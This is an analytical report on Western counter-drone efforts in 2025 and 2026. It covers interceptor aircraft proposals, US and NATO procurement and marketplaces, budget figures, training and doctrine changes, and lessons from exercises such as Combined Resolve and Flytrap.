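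In *NATO Needs a Drone-Interceptor Squadron*, Bronk (2026) favours the L-39NG, a two-seat Czech jet. It costs about as much to operate as a propeller-driven trainer, and its manufacturer has more spare capacity than competitors do. It can easily reach 300 knots (556 kilometres an hour) at medium altitude while carrying external equipment, and it handles well below 100 knots, slow enough to intercept a Gerbera. In August, Bronk flew one against simulated Geran-4s and reports no difficulty intercepting them at up to 270 knots at medium altitude and 220 knots at low altitude.

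The second seat is for someone to search with a thermal camera, because the squadron would have to work at night, in poor weather and without reliable satellite navigation. NATO runs a shared fleet of airborne radar aircraft, so much of the staff work for a multinational unit has already been done.

The proposal's most serious weakness is that the L-39NG has no radar. Controllers on the ground or in a radar aircraft must guide it to the drone, so it doesn't help where the defenders' radars detect the drone late or lose track of it. In November, sensors lost track of a drone that had crossed all of Latvia.

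A trainer flying at 300 knots is also only 56 kilometres an hour faster than a Geran-4 flying at 500 kilometres an hour, so closing a 5-kilometre gap from behind would take more than five minutes and 45 kilometres of flight. The L-39NG can probably fly faster than 300 knots, but the Geran-5 is faster too. Bronk's test used simulated targets. A real Geran may dive when it detects a rocket's guidance laser, and may also carry a missile.

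A single squadron could not cover the whole eastern flank. Some drones spend three minutes over Romania, and an L-39NG at 300 knots flies 28 kilometres in that time, so it would already have to be in the air nearby. Keeping one aircraft airborne around the clock takes 8,760 flying hours a year, or about 18 aircraft flying 500 hours each. Fewer would be needed if they flew only when intelligence or radar gave warning. Russian attacks on the Danube ports often give such warning, but stray drones over the Baltic states are less predictable.

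The crews would also need each host country's permission to fire, and their shots would pose the same risk to people on the ground as a fighter pilot's. In a war with Russia, one squadron would face thousands of drones and would need protection from Russian aircraft. The case for the squadron is strongest in peacetime, when the drones come one or two at a time and every interception by a fighter uses up flying hours that NATO may need later.

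## 2025 to 2026: changes in procurement

Cheaper weapons help only forces that have enough of them. Ukraine's armed forces received 200,000 interceptor drones in the first four months of 2026. NATO opened its first catalogue of counter-drone systems in November 2026, and three weeks later no one had ordered from it. American and European governments have announced large sums since 2025, but most of these are pledges, requests or contract ceilings.

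### A decade of American spending

In a September 2025 study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Pettyjohn and Campbell added up Pentagon spending from 2015 to 2025 on anything that could help stop a drone. By their figures, the total rose from $4.8 billion to a planned $7.4 billion in 2025 dollars. They call this more than a doubling, but it is a rise of 54 percent.

Counter-drone spending peaked in 2018, after Islamic State began bombing with quadcopters, and again in 2023, after the invasion of Ukraine. But the Army cut its purchases of Coyote interceptors below the 2021 level, buying only 375 in 2022 and 2023, and then bought 1,213 in the next two years. A factory cannot easily plan production when orders triple and may fall again.

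Lasers and microwave weapons received $3.3 billion over the decade, and none reached full deployment. The Army spent about $1.7 billion of that, mostly on lasers and only about $80 million on microwaves, which Pettyjohn and Campbell consider more promising against swarms. The Stinger missile has trouble following small electric drones because they give off little heat, yet its replacements will not enter production until 2028 to 2030.

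In 2024 the Army announced nine new counter-drone batteries, with 15 to 20 Coyote launchers per battery that hold four missiles each. A battery would have 60 to 80 shots before reloading, enough for 30 to 40 drones at two missiles per drone. The division it protects may hold nearly 20 miles of front, and almost all the launchers were meant for fixed sites.

The number of drones the Army could engage depends on how many launchers and Coyote interceptors it has, so those counts measure the gap better than total spending, which includes Patriots.

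### A simulated war over Taiwan

CNAS also ran a tabletop exercise set 42 days into a war between the United States and China, when both had used up their stocks of advanced long-range missiles and interceptors. Three teams played American planners, positioning forces and planning defences against attacks the organisers had written in advance. One scenario put US Marines on the small Japanese island of Yonaguni, close to Taiwan. The other spread Air Force fighters over several bases on Mindanao, in the southern Philippines, with Army air defences.

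| Place | Chinese attack |
|---|---|
| Yonaguni | 18 propeller drones in three waves, two minutes apart |
| Yonaguni | An uncrewed boat that releases FPV and other attack drones |
| Yonaguni | An autonomous swarm of about 220 FPV drones |
| Mindanao | 20 jet drones in four waves, one minute apart |
| Mindanao | 35 jet drones, four cruise missiles and a ballistic missile |
| Mindanao | 30 autonomous jet drones launched together |

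Yonaguni covers less than 11 square miles, so the Marines' positions could protect one another, which meant they had enough weapons for the first two attacks. The bases on Mindanao are about 100 miles apart, far beyond the reach of most counter-drone weapons, and there was not enough equipment to defend them all. American plans for Taiwan depend on spreading forces out so that Chinese missiles cannot destroy them together. But each new site needs its own radar, weapons and stock of interceptors to defend against cheap drones, and someone has to deliver them under fire.

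Pettyjohn and Campbell expect that most of the drones would pin American forces down rather than destroy them. Repeated attacks would also use up interceptors and leave the bases open to later attacks. Weapons that engage one drone at a time would eventually run out or fail to re-aim fast enough. Microwave weapons could help against a swarm, but China will probably shield some of its drones against them.

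The exercise cannot predict who would win. The Chinese side followed a script, so it did not adapt to the American plans, and the organisers had to estimate the performance of Chinese drones that do not yet exist. They also gave the Americans lasers, microwave weapons and interceptor drones in limited numbers, but still more than the real force had in service. The finding about distance depends least on these assumptions, because Mindanao's bases are 100 miles apart regardless of which drones China builds.

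### Easy tests and slow purchases

Pettyjohn and Campbell say that tests against easy imitation drones create false confidence. The prototypes that failed in the Middle East had passed such tests. Tests of weapons that use electromagnetic energy are also unrealistic. Testers limit laser shots for fear of hitting satellites, which may be why the laser vehicles sent to the Middle East in 2024 disappointed the soldiers who used them. Pettyjohn and Campbell recommend harder tests at home and more trials with partners in real combat, as in Ukraine.

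Better intelligence could make test targets more realistic. In November 2026 the Pentagon's counter-drone task force signed an agreement with American intelligence agencies on assessing threats (Vincent 2026, *Counter-UAS task force turns to Intelligence Community for input*). The agreement will improve tests only if somebody builds new targets based on the assessments soon enough.

Even a realistic test goes out of date as tactics change. Claudio Palestini, who heads innovation and technology adoption at NATO, told Defense News (2026) that drone tactics in Ukraine changed every two to three weeks on average between 2023 and 2025. A plan NATO adopted in 2025 allows up to 24 months to bring a new technology into service (AFCEA, 2026). At that rate, tactics could change 35 to 52 times in that period. Palestini admits that NATO sometimes signs a contract and then finds that its requirements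 are "perhaps obsolete".

The usual procurement process causes some of this delay. According to UK Defence Journal, NATO members first agree on a shared list of requirements and then buy one product that meets it. Manufacturers therefore design against the drones that officers had in mind when they wrote the list. Palestini wants governments to describe the problem and buy the best available product, as people do with phones.

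Fast procurement matters more for some equipment than for others. A shelter or a net will work against many generations of drone, and a good radar may need only new software. Jammers lose their value when drones stop using radio, and interceptors lose theirs when their targets get faster. Governments could buy shelters, nets and radars through ordinary procurement and reserve faster methods for jammers, interceptors and software.

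### The American task force

Joint Interagency Task Force 401 (JIATF 401) replaced the joint counter-drone office in August 2025. The old office assessed and recommended systems, but the services decided whether to buy them. The task force's director, Brigadier General Matthew Ross, can spend up to $50 million on a project and reports to the deputy defense secretary. The task force also works with civilian agencies that protect airports, borders and public events.

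The main new tool of the Pentagon's counter-drone task force is an online marketplace, which Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon launches online marketplace for counter-UAS technology*, compares to Amazon. The start-up Kaizen Laboratories built the current version in under nine weeks on a $15 million contract, and it went live at the end of July 2026, according to Kloepfel Consulting's *Pentagon accelerates procurement of anti-drone technology with AI platform* (2026). Military units, police forces and foreign governments can compare approved systems, get recommendations from AI software and request what they want. Williams (2026), in *Pentagon counterdrone task force has a new AI-powered marketplace*, reports that one aim is to speed up arms sales to allies. The defence act signed in December 2025 gave trained state and local police the power to stop dangerous drones, so the marketplace has more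 potential domestic customers.

Purchases so far have been small. The first came to $13 million (PubK, *Counter-UAS Marketplace Streamlines Acquisition, First Purchases Total $13 Million*), and Kloepfel Consulting puts the later total at $21 million. That is less than a third of the $74 million the Congressional Budget Office estimates for the fullest defence of one base. In September the task force also awarded more than $25 million for US Southern Command, which covers most of Latin America (Vance 2026, *JIATF-401 Expands C-UAS for USSOUTHCOM*).

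On 29 September the task force signed ten counter-drone contracts with ceilings totaling $4.15 billion, but it committed only about $50 million that day, or 1.2 percent, according to Nexithon Technologies' *JIATF-401 Puts $4.15B of Counter-Drone IDIQs on the Shelf* (2026), from an investment site. Seven companies can sell up to $500 million each, and two up to $250 million each. The smallest contract, for the SMASH rifle sight, has a ceiling of $150 million.

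A contract of this kind fixes the terms and a maximum, but guarantees no orders. It lets the task force order quickly from any of the ten companies, without a new competition. Within a week the task force had ordered $10.24 million of radars from one of them, SRC. Nexithon Technologies also writes that about $500 million of radar work had "moved" under the contracts by 7 October. That figure is hard to reconcile with the single order it describes, and may be the ceiling of another contract.

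The task force has also begun to use exercise results in its buying plans. After the counter-drone exercise Falcon Peak, it used AI agents to help decide what to purchase (Vincent, 2026, *How AI agents are informing JIATF-401's procurement plans after Falcon Peak*). On its first anniversary, though, it still had "a ton of work to do", according to the headline of *One year in, America's counter-drone task force* (Vincent, 2026).

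### The Army's $994 million

The US Army asked Congress for $994 million to buy defences against small drones in fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. Breaking Defense's *Here's how the Army plans to spend nearly $1 billion* gives the breakdown.

| Purpose | Request ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Counter-drone batteries, mobile platforms and sensors | 414 |
| Bases and other fixed sites | 165 |
| Interceptors and other means of defeat | 132 |
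| Handheld and wearable equipment for squads and soldiers | 108 |
| Equipment for brigades and smaller units | 80 |
| Lasers and other directed energy | 66 |
| Launchers for one battery | 24 |
| Support for equipment already bought | 5 |

Congress provided $596 million for the same purposes in fiscal 2026, so the request is a 67 percent increase. A one-off budget package supplied $260 million of the 2026 money. The 2027 request is entirely for regular annual funding, which would nearly triple from $336 million. Regular funding matters to manufacturers because Congress is more likely to repeat it.

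The request addresses one of CNAS's main complaints by putting about $600 million, or 61 percent, into mobile batteries and equipment for brigades, squads and soldiers, though some of the battery money may go to units that stay in one place. The $165 million for fixed sites would fully equip only two bases at the Congressional Budget Office's price.

The Army would still have few interceptors. It plans to buy 800 ordinary interceptors, 24 newer missiles and 29 weapons that stop drones by other means. At the Coyote's price, 800 interceptors would cost about $101 million, which is consistent with the $132 million budget line. If each drone required two interceptors, they would stop 400 drones, fewer than Russia launches at Ukraine in two days. The separate budget line for batteries may include more interceptors, but the public budget papers contain few details.

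This line covers only the Army's purchases, so it understates what the United States would spend on the problem. The line is only about 0.07% of a defence request of nearly $1.5 trillion. The Army needed Congress's approval before it could spend the money.

### Drone Dominance

The Pentagon's largest purchase of cheap drones is for attack. In July 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the services to treat small drones as consumables, like ammunition, so that units can buy them quickly and lose them without paperwork. Under the Drone Dominance programme that followed, companies enter their drones in a series of contests, soldiers fly them, and the Pentagon orders from the winners. Each round is meant to buy more drones from fewer companies, with the price per drone falling from $5,000 to $2,300.

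The method fixes two faults that CNAS found in counter-drone buying. Soldiers judge the product before the Pentagon commits much money, and manufacturers can see several years of orders ahead. Buying 30,000 drones at the first price and another 270,000 at the last would cost about $770 million, which is similar to the Army's counter-drone request. Ukraine made 300,000 FPV drones in about five weeks of 2025.

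The programme could help defenders indirectly, even though attack drones do not protect a barracks. Interceptor drones need many of the same motors, batteries, cameras and radios, so a factory with steady orders for attack drones could also supply interceptors. The Army could also use the attack drones as realistic targets. Neither benefit is automatic, because interceptors have to fly much faster than attack drones and need a radar to guide them to the target.

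### NATO's pledge

NATO's members launched an initiative called Drone Edge at their Ankara summit on 7 July 2026. According to NATO's text, they committed to invest over $40 billion in counter-drone capabilities over five years and promised a counter-drone marketplace and more trained drone operators.

At $74 million each, $40 billion would equip about 540 bases. Five years of support at $5 million a year raises the price to $99 million per base and cuts the number to about 400. The United States alone has 824 military installations on a federal list, and equipping 400 bases would leave nothing for troops on the move, power stations or replacement interceptors. The pledge is therefore large enough to defend the most important sites of 32 countries well, but not every site.

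It is unclear how much of the money is new, because the text does not give a starting level, each country's share or a definition of counter-drone spending. If members count as broadly as CNAS did, American spending at the 2025 rate of $7.4 billion a year would total $37 billion over five years, and the other 31 members would need to spend only $3 billion. If they count only equipment designed for small drones, $8 billion a year would be about eight times the Army's request. Without a definition, governments could meet the pledge by reclassifying Patriot orders as counter-drone spending.

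### How an order passes through the marketplace

NATO opened its marketplace on 5 November 2026 with 16 products from five companies: Alta Ares of France, Quantum Systems of Germany, OSL UK, and the American firms Axon and Northrop Grumman. The NATO Communications and Information Agency runs the marketplace and assessed the products against four test scenarios. *Procurement in one day* (Cazalet, 2026) describes the scenarios.

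| Scenario | What the system must protect |
|---|---|
| Point | A command post or other small site |
| Area | A site up to 3 kilometres across, such as an airbase |
| Border | A 20-kilometre stretch |
| Convoy | A column 300 metres long, moving at up to 50 kilometres an hour |

The Congressional Budget Office's model base is 8 kilometres wide, so an area system would protect only part of it. Covering Latvia's borders with Russia and Belarus, which run for about 455 kilometres, would take 23 border systems side by side.

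An order has four steps:

1. A government tells the agency what it needs to protect, and the agency matches the need to a scenario.
2. The government chooses a product from the catalogue. It can buy or lease, and it can try the system before deciding.
3. The agency places an order under the contract it has already signed with the company. Only then does anybody commit money.
4. The company delivers. Palestini has promised that this will take 90 days, according to Nexithon Technologies' *A 2024 Startup Took Six of NATO's Sixteen Counter-Drone Lots* (2026).

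Under the original plan in NCIA's *Notification of Intent to Invite Bids* (2025), the agency would also have asked every approved company in a category for a price and given them about two weeks to answer. At the launch, NATO said members could buy from the catalogue with no further tender, according to The Brussels Times' *NATO launches counter-drone tech marketplace to fast-track new defence capacities* (2026). Dropping the quotes saves two weeks out of about 15. The 90-day delivery period now makes up nearly all of the wait, and meeting it depends on factories having stock.

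Setting up the marketplace took much longer than using it should. In December 2025 the agency expected to award the contracts on 30 June 2026. In May Palestini planned to have 18 products under contract by the summer, with a best-value and a cheapest option for each of nine needs. The agency ended up with 16 products under contract, four months after the June date.

The contracts run for 18 months, although the agency had planned to hold a new competition every year to bring in newer technology. NATO says it will hold regular competitions, and companies can have modified products retested. A longer contract gives manufacturers more certainty, but it may keep an outdated jammer in the catalogue.

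Bidders could offer only systems already in use with NATO forces, which kept out prototypes like those that failed in the Middle East. The rule also kept out the newest products. Regular use does not prove that a system works against a jet-powered Geran. In May, Palestini planned to run standardised tests of all the systems in September to give buyers some assurance of performance. Cazalet notes that the launch announcements did not identify the 16 products, so outsiders cannot compare them with the mixed results in Latvia that spring.

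Nobody had placed an order by 27 November, according to Nexithon Technologies. Three weeks is a short time for a government to choose an air defence system, so the lack of orders proves little yet. The only shared funding is €3.1 million for trials, about a twentieth of the cost of fully defending one American base. National budgets have to cover everything else, so a quick contract won't help a government that hasn't set money aside.

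### European programmes

The EU's own plan, the European Drone Defence Initiative, is meant to connect national sensors and weapons into one network. It began as a proposal for a "drone wall" along the eastern border after Russian drones entered Poland in September 2025. The European Commission's roadmap that October called for a first working version by the end of 2026 and a complete one by the end of 2027. The EU does not own air defences, so its members have to buy them. They can borrow from a €150 billion EU loan fund, but the fund also has to cover other arms.

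In February 2026, France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Britain announced a smaller joint programme to develop low-cost effectors and autonomous drones. An effector is whatever stops the target, such as a missile or a jammer. The five countries want to start with a low-cost ground-launched weapon against drones and missiles, which they hope to have by 2027. The programme addresses the shortage of small missiles that Goncharuk complained about. Its weakness is that five governments must agree on one design, a step NATO's marketplace is meant to avoid.

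National programmes can move faster because only one government has to decide. Norway has a contract with OSL UK worth up to 938 million kroner (about €82.5 million). The full amount would cover little more than one base at the Congressional Budget Office's price for the most complete defence. Norway could protect more sites by buying less for each, but only against simpler drones.

Europe is furthest behind in interceptor production. Alta Ares and the missile maker MBDA plan to build several hundred interceptors a month from early 2027, according to Nexithon Technologies. Ukraine's armed forces received an average of about 1,700 a day in the first four months of 2026. Germany is paying for 15,000 interceptor drones that Quantum Systems is delivering to Ukraine's National Guard, but the design is Ukrainian. Paying for Ukrainian drones may be the quickest way for Europeans to get large numbers,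 though Ukraine will want most of them while the war lasts.

### Making the systems work together

When militaries buy from many companies, each system comes with its own screen and software. The American crews in the Middle East already had this problem, and soldiers had to watch several screens at once and pass targets between systems by hand.

NCIA (2026) reports that 40 companies brought more than 60 counter-drone systems and 40 command programs to an exercise in the Netherlands in May 2026. If each system needed its own connection to each program, engineers would have to write and maintain at least 2,400 connections. With one shared standard, they would need about 100, one for each system and program. NATO's marketplace notice gives SAPIENT, which links sensors to command software, as an example of a standard that mobile systems should support.

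According to NCIA, the best command programs from the Netherlands went on to a second exercise, Baltic Trust 26, which tested whether they helped troops and their commanders in realistic conditions. Connecting equipment is harder in war, when an opponent jams the links and companies keep updating their software. Any update can break a connection that worked the week before.

NATO has a second, stricter catalogue. According to Unmanned Airspace, NATO's support and procurement agency has signed five contracts for portable and deployable systems that all use the same kind of command software, to which buyers can add radars, cameras, microphones, jammers or interceptors. This makes integration much easier but ties buyers to that software even if a better option appears. Governments can also buy through the American marketplace or their own national ones, so neighbouring countries may still choose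 systems that cannot share tracking data.

### Parts from China

The new buying methods do little to remove Chinese parts from cheap drones. NATO's marketplace notice lists performance, compatibility, maturity, price, support and delivery time as selection criteria, but not the origin of parts. Alta Ares has agreed to put its guidance software in the Bullet, a Ukrainian interceptor, and most Ukrainian drones rely on Chinese components.

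Under the EU's loan fund, parts from outside the EU, its close partners in the European free trade area and Ukraine may make up at most 35 percent of a product's cost. For a $4,000 interceptor, the limit is $1,400, more than enough for Chinese motors and batteries. A limit based on cost does not prevent dependence on a part that is cheap but hard to replace.

American law is stricter on electronics, but its 2019 ban on Chinese components in military drones left out motors and batteries. The Drone Dominance price target of $2,300 makes replacing them harder, because manufacturers can reach it sooner with Chinese motors. Those that buy American or European motors now will be better protected if Beijing stops exports. The Pentagon could pay more per drone to reduce that risk, or guarantee large orders for motors and batteries so that those made outside China become cheaper over time.

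## 2025 to 2026: changes in training and doctrine

Western armies used to leave low-flying aircraft to air defence specialists, and new weapons do little for soldiers who still expect somebody else to deal with drones. The US Army had disbanded most of its specialist units for this task by 2017, and since 2025 its leaders have argued that every unit must protect itself. Stassis (2026) reports in *US soldiers must train on ‘new basics’ of unmanned systems, officials say* that the 2nd Cavalry Regiment, an American unit stationed in Germany, teaches this as "new basics". Its soldiers learn to fly small drones, stop enemy ones, use ground robots and hide their radio emissions, alongside older basics such as marksmanship and map reading.

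According to the U.S. Army's *Eyes on the Horizon*, small drones leave a commander only seconds to decide, so asking a central air defence headquarters for permission no longer works at the front. Mainly for this reason, the Army proposes giving junior leaders both the equipment and the authority to act. However, giving more people authority to fire increases the risk of shooting down a friendly aircraft.

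The best evidence that non-specialists can stop drones comes from American bases in Iraq, Syria and Jordan, where soldiers who were mostly not air defenders stopped 81 percent of the attacking drones. But they had radars and Coyote interceptors, which a rifle company on the move does not carry. Specialists are still needed because an infantry squad cannot stop a Geran-4 flying at 450 kilometres an hour.

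### A company, an air base and a convoy

A company on the move cannot carry enough weapons to shoot down every drone that finds it, so it has to avoid being seen. *Military publishes handbook on how to identify, react to, and hide from* (Nieberg, 2026) describes a pocket guide for ordinary troops that the Pentagon's counter-drone task force published in September 2026. The guide covers how to scan the sky and judge distance, and how a lit cigarette, shiny glasses or discarded ration packets can give a position away. It divides drone defence into four steps: detect the drone, track and identify it, defeat it, and report it. Reporting matters because the drone's next target may be the next company along the road.

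For the third step, a company has rifles with SMASH sights, wearable jammers and whatever its vehicles carry. In Lithuania in May 2026, the crew of a Bradley, a tracked infantry fighting vehicle, practised shooting at a drone with its 25-millimetre cannon (photograph in Elliott, 2026, *Defeating the swarm*).

A company that uses radar to find drones gives away its position whenever the radar transmits. Collins (2025), in *V Corps leaders share lessons learned on counter-UAS training from Project Flytrap*, reports that soldiers can attack without revealing themselves if they use only sensors that do not transmit. But those sensors either have a short range or miss fibre-optic drones, so a company that uses only them gets less warning of these drones, which it cannot jam.

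An air base, by contrast, is at a known location, so its radars can transmit freely, and guards and mechanics can take turns as lookouts. Above all, the base needs people who are not air defenders to be disciplined about taking shelter. At Tower 22 nobody told the troops to take cover, though a warning drill takes almost no resources. Aircraft need shelters or nets, and spreading the aircraft over several airfields limits the damage from one raid, but each extra airfield needs its own defences. The base commander also needs to know when to fire, which the task force's clearer guidance for commanders was meant to settle. Air University describes that guidance as decisive.

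Supply convoys are especially exposed because they have to use roads. By September 2026, Ukrainian crews were hunting Russian trucks every day on the highways to occupied Crimea. *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea's highways* (Farrell, 2026) gives a firsthand account of one team launching a Zozulia, a large one-way attack drone with a petrol engine and a wooden propeller. An operator steers it over satellite internet from a control room that can be anywhere in Ukraine. Trucks far behind the front, which used to need little protection, now need lookouts and weapons.

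Spreading out helps a convoy survive but makes it harder to defend. NATO's marketplace describes a convoy as a column 300 metres long, which fits ten trucks about 33 metres apart. If the trucks drive 100 metres apart, one drone is less likely to damage two of them, but the column grows to 900 metres and needs three defensive systems that each cover 300 metres.

Shorter halts reduce a convoy's exposure to drones and need no new equipment. If a scout drone finds a parked convoy 10 kilometres from the nearest FPV crew, and the crew takes 30 seconds to launch, a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour arrives after six and a half minutes. Trucks that leave sooner may escape. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that an American armoured brigade practised faster refuelling for this reason at a training rotation in California, and used drones to carry some supplies. The US Army has also added advice on drone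 defence to its doctrine for tank platoons.

### What the exercises showed

Several exercises since 2025 have tested these ideas.

| Exercise | Place and date | Design |
|---|---|---|
| Hedgehog | Estonia, May 2025 | British, Estonian and other NATO troops against Ukrainian drone crews |
| Flytrap 4.0 | Poland, July 2025 | US and British troops against almost 300 drones |
| Combined Resolve | Germany, April–May 2026 | About 3,500 US troops against an opposing force with Ukrainian drone crews |
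| Flytrap 5.0 | Lithuania, April–May 2026 | US infantry against British paratroopers, both using new equipment |
| FUSE | Latvia, October 2026 | Two weeks of NATO experiments with networks, targeting and drone defence |

Ukrainian crews won easily in the exercises they joined. At Hedgehog, they beat the British and Estonian troops and an American detachment, according to Tencent News's Chinese summary of an August 2026 Wall Street Journal report. They also outperformed every NATO unit at a Swedish-led exercise in spring 2026.

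Combined Resolve is the best documented of these defeats. Most of the Americans belonged to an armoured brigade from Texas that had to attack positions held by the training area's permanent opposing force. *Ukrainian drones outperform US forces in Germany exercise* (Gökmen, 2026) reports that the 412th Regiment of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, known as Nemesis, reinforced the defenders. Scout drones spotted the armoured vehicles by the dust they raised, and Ukrainian crews then attacked them with bomber and FPV drones. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drone regiment ‘decimates’ 3,500-strong U.S. armored brigade combat team* reports that the crews "destroyed" vehicles so quickly that umpires had to keep returning them to play.

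Captain Allan Watson, who commanded a company of Bradleys there, thinks press reports of a "drubbing" left out how his soldiers adapted. In *My unit took on Ukraine's 'Nemesis' drone hunters. Here's what really happened* (2026), he writes that Ukrainian drones were watching when his column drove through the only gate into the 14-by-27-kilometre training area. His company then spread out, hid its vehicles in dense forest and moved through steep ravines, according to Militarnyi's *U.S. Army Commander Shares How His Unit Countered Ukrainian Drones* (2026). Watson's simulated losses included tanks and Bradleys, but he maintains that armour still protected its crews and got them to their objectives. He also found that far fewer drones flew when his troops pressed the drone crews.

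Accounts differ on what equipment the Americans had. Watson writes that his company lacked the counter-drone equipment it wanted, and Militarnyi reports that it had none. The Wall Street Journal reported that the brigade had standard jammers and counter-drone systems, and a photograph in Militarnyi's own article shows an American soldier using electronic countermeasures at the exercise. The brigade most likely had some older equipment, little of which reached Watson's company. According to Tencent's summary, brigades with the newest equipment and tactics have done much better in similar exercises. That is encouraging for the Army's plans if those brigades faced opponents as good as Nemesis.

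The US Army and British partners began the Flytrap series in March 2025 to find out which counter-drone systems soldiers could use, starting with squads and platoons. By July a battalion was attacking and defending around the clock in Poland. Infantry soldiers learned to build and counter drones in eight-hour classes over three days. They built almost 300 drones of about a dozen models, some with thermal cameras and some controlled through fibre-optic cables. As expected, the radio detectors missed the fibre-optic drones, so the troops had to find them with microphones or cameras. Company engineers worked beside the soldiers in bad weather to fix batteries that drained too fast and equipment that did not fit allied vehicles.

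Flytrap 5.0 moved to Lithuania the next spring, with American infantry in Stryker armoured vehicles facing the British Parachute Regiment. In *Counter-drone crucible* (Elliott, 2026), the American company commander, Captain Brendan Printup, calls it the first such test by a whole troop, a unit of roughly company size. The battalion in Poland had done a larger test the summer before, so he probably meant the first in which Stryker crews fought drones from their vehicles. Estimates of the equipment tested range from "more than 20 pieces" in Defense One's *US infantry's drone-warfare experiments are getting bigger* (2026) to more than 50 technologies in Stassis's report, perhaps because the higher figure includes software and ground robots.

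Neither Collins nor Elliott reports what share of the drones the soldiers stopped. Flytrap is therefore weak evidence of how much protection the equipment gives, though it is good evidence of which equipment troops can carry, power and understand. Major Jared Whitaker, who leads the assessment, said that "in some ways failure is still success" because companies learn what to fix. The Army plans to expand the next round to a full brigade.

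FUSE was the public end of a longer run of experiments. Cazalet (2026), in *Zerstörung von 9 Millionen Drohnen pro Jahr*, describes the last three days, from 28 to 30 October, at the Ādaži base in Latvia. NATO had combined three strands of work there and at the Sēlija range:

- a digital network linking the sensors, commanders and weapons of different countries
- software that turns the shared data into a common picture of targets and proposes options
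- layered defence against drones, using that network and picture

The Layered Counter-UAS Initiative (LCI-X) covers drone defence, and NATO's Allied Command Transformation (2026) presents it as a way to get from experiments to usable equipment faster. Its first event, on Romania's Black Sea coast that spring, involved about 500 people and 215 technical systems (Chomsky, *NATO tests layered counter-drone defences in Romania*).

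In Latvia, Cazalet used a thermal camera to photograph a Shahed-like target that kept gliding as it lost height after an interceptor had hit it. A defender might count that as a kill, but over a town the drone could still have come down on a house. His headline, "Destruction of 9 million drones a year", suggests the scale NATO has in mind. That is somewhat more than the number of FPV drones Russia plans to produce in 2026, and it works out at almost 25,000 a day, a rate no exercise has come near.

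### What an exercise cannot show

Umpires at Combined Resolve counted a vehicle as destroyed if a drone hovered over it or came within a set distance. In combat, drones that get that close often fail to destroy armour. Watling and Reynolds's field notes from Ukraine suggest that fewer than half of FPV hits on tanks destroyed them, so 40 tanks "destroyed" under the umpires' rule might mean fewer than 20 destroyed in war. Nets or cages welded to a turret also make no difference under the rule.

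Exercises are also too easy in other ways. Soldiers do not fear for their lives, crews do not have to repair drones under shellfire, and units that lose vehicles get them back. These "respawns" let soldiers practise again, but they hide the combined effect of losing equipment and running out of ammunition by the third day of a battle.

The brigade's opponent, Nemesis, is one of Ukraine's best units, and one of its soldiers was said to have killed nearly 500 people in battle. An average Russian crew would probably do worse. The Army also designs these exercises so that visiting units lose and learn. The defeat at Hohenfels is therefore good evidence that the brigade arrived unprepared for being watched continuously, but it cannot be used to predict how an armoured brigade would fare against Russia. The improvement over two weeks is arguably the more useful finding, because concealment and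 dispersal are easy to teach.

### Separate drone branches

Ukraine has made drones a branch of its armed forces, the Unmanned Systems Forces, with its own regiments and commanders. The main benefit is that Ukraine can concentrate its best drone units on one objective. In *Meet the Elite Ukrainian Drone Units, ‘Ace’ Pilots Targeting Russian Fuel Trucks*, Korshak (2026) reports that Ukraine sent these units against the supply lines to Crimea in one campaign. This would have been harder if each front-line brigade had kept its own best pilots. A separate branch can also promote people for their skill with drones and spread new tactics quickly.

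From February 2025, the 2nd Cavalry Regiment gave its formations their own drone sections, whose soldiers build and fly the aircraft, according to the U.S. Army's *Revolutionizing Warfare*. One operator said he could have a drone in the air in about 30 seconds. A company that had to request one from another branch would wait much longer, and the drone might already be in use elsewhere. However, skill varies between units when each has its own drones, and every unit needs spare parts and a workshop.

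Ukraine has specialist drone regiments, and its front-line brigades also fly their own bombers and FPV drones. A specialist branch suits attacks on roads 100 kilometres away, which can wait for the best crews, but every unit needs some crews of its own for immediate self-defence. Interceptor drones fall in between, because hitting a Shahed takes a skilled pilot but the Shahed passes any one place in minutes. Western armies are also much smaller than Ukraine's, and one that moved its best pilots into a new branch might leave ordinary companies with nobody to teach them.

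### Schools, handbooks and NATO's pledge

The American centre for counter-drone training is the Joint Counter-Small Unmanned Aircraft System University at Fort Sill, Oklahoma. It is part of the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, which is expanding training for troops at bases in the United States and abroad, according to Defense and Munitions' *Joint Interagency Task Force 401 expands counter-drone training*. JKO (2025), the military's online training service, lists three courses that the school and the task force developed and plan to update regularly. The first covers the basics of small drones, so clerks and mechanics can take it as well as gunners.

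Joint Interagency Task Force 401 (2026) also published a handbook in July 2026 on the principles of drone defence for readers in government, industry and universities. The September pocket guide was the first unclassified edition. The previous year's edition was secret, so the soldiers who most needed it could not carry it into the field, which made it nearly useless to them.

Printed advice goes out of date quickly when drone tactics can change every two or three weeks, as they have in Ukraine. The sections on hiding, spreading out and reporting should stay useful longer than the catalogue of drones and jammers at the back.

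At the Ankara summit in July 2026, NATO announced that members "aim" to train five times as many drone operators by the end of 2027 (NATO, 2026), while Secretary General Mark Rutte called this a commitment in remarks published by NATO. To help, the alliance is extending NATO Flight Training Europe, a shared scheme for aircrew, to drone operators. The scheme has 20 members and 16 training centres in eight countries.

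The deadline is tight for a country that already has many operators. One with 500 would need to train 2,000 more in just under 18 months, or about 110 a month, plus replacements for anyone who leaves. A country with 20 would need to train only 80. The pledge gives no starting numbers or skill standard, so outsiders cannot tell how demanding it is. It also covers only drone operators, not counter-drone personnel. The two overlap, because interceptor pilots need the same basic skills and counter-drone exercises need people to fly the targets. But an army could meet the target without teaching its truck drivers what to do when a drone appears.

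### How far to reorganise

Some people want to go beyond training and rebuild armies around cheap drones. Britain has come closest to adopting the idea. Espreso reports that under the "20-40-40" plan Britain announced in May 2025, 40 percent of the force would be expendable attack drones, 40 percent reusable drones, and only 20 percent heavy equipment such as tanks and artillery. Defense News (2025) frames the question by comparing $500 drones with $5 million tanks. In a report covered by The National (2025), Robert Tollast urges governments to treat drone supply like ammunition or fuel supply and warns that Britain has been slow to expand production.

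Justin Bronk sets out the opposing case in RUSI's *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with ‘Drones’*, an essay from August 2025. He makes four arguments:

1. Russia has the world's strongest defences against drones, so an army that relies on them attacks where Russia is best prepared.
2. The more Ukraine depends on drones, the more Russia can concentrate on stopping them. NATO would face the result.
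3. Ukraine leads the world in using drones and was still slowly losing ground.
4. NATO's real strength is air power, and money spent on destroying Russia's air defences would deter Moscow more than drones that European factories would make slowly.

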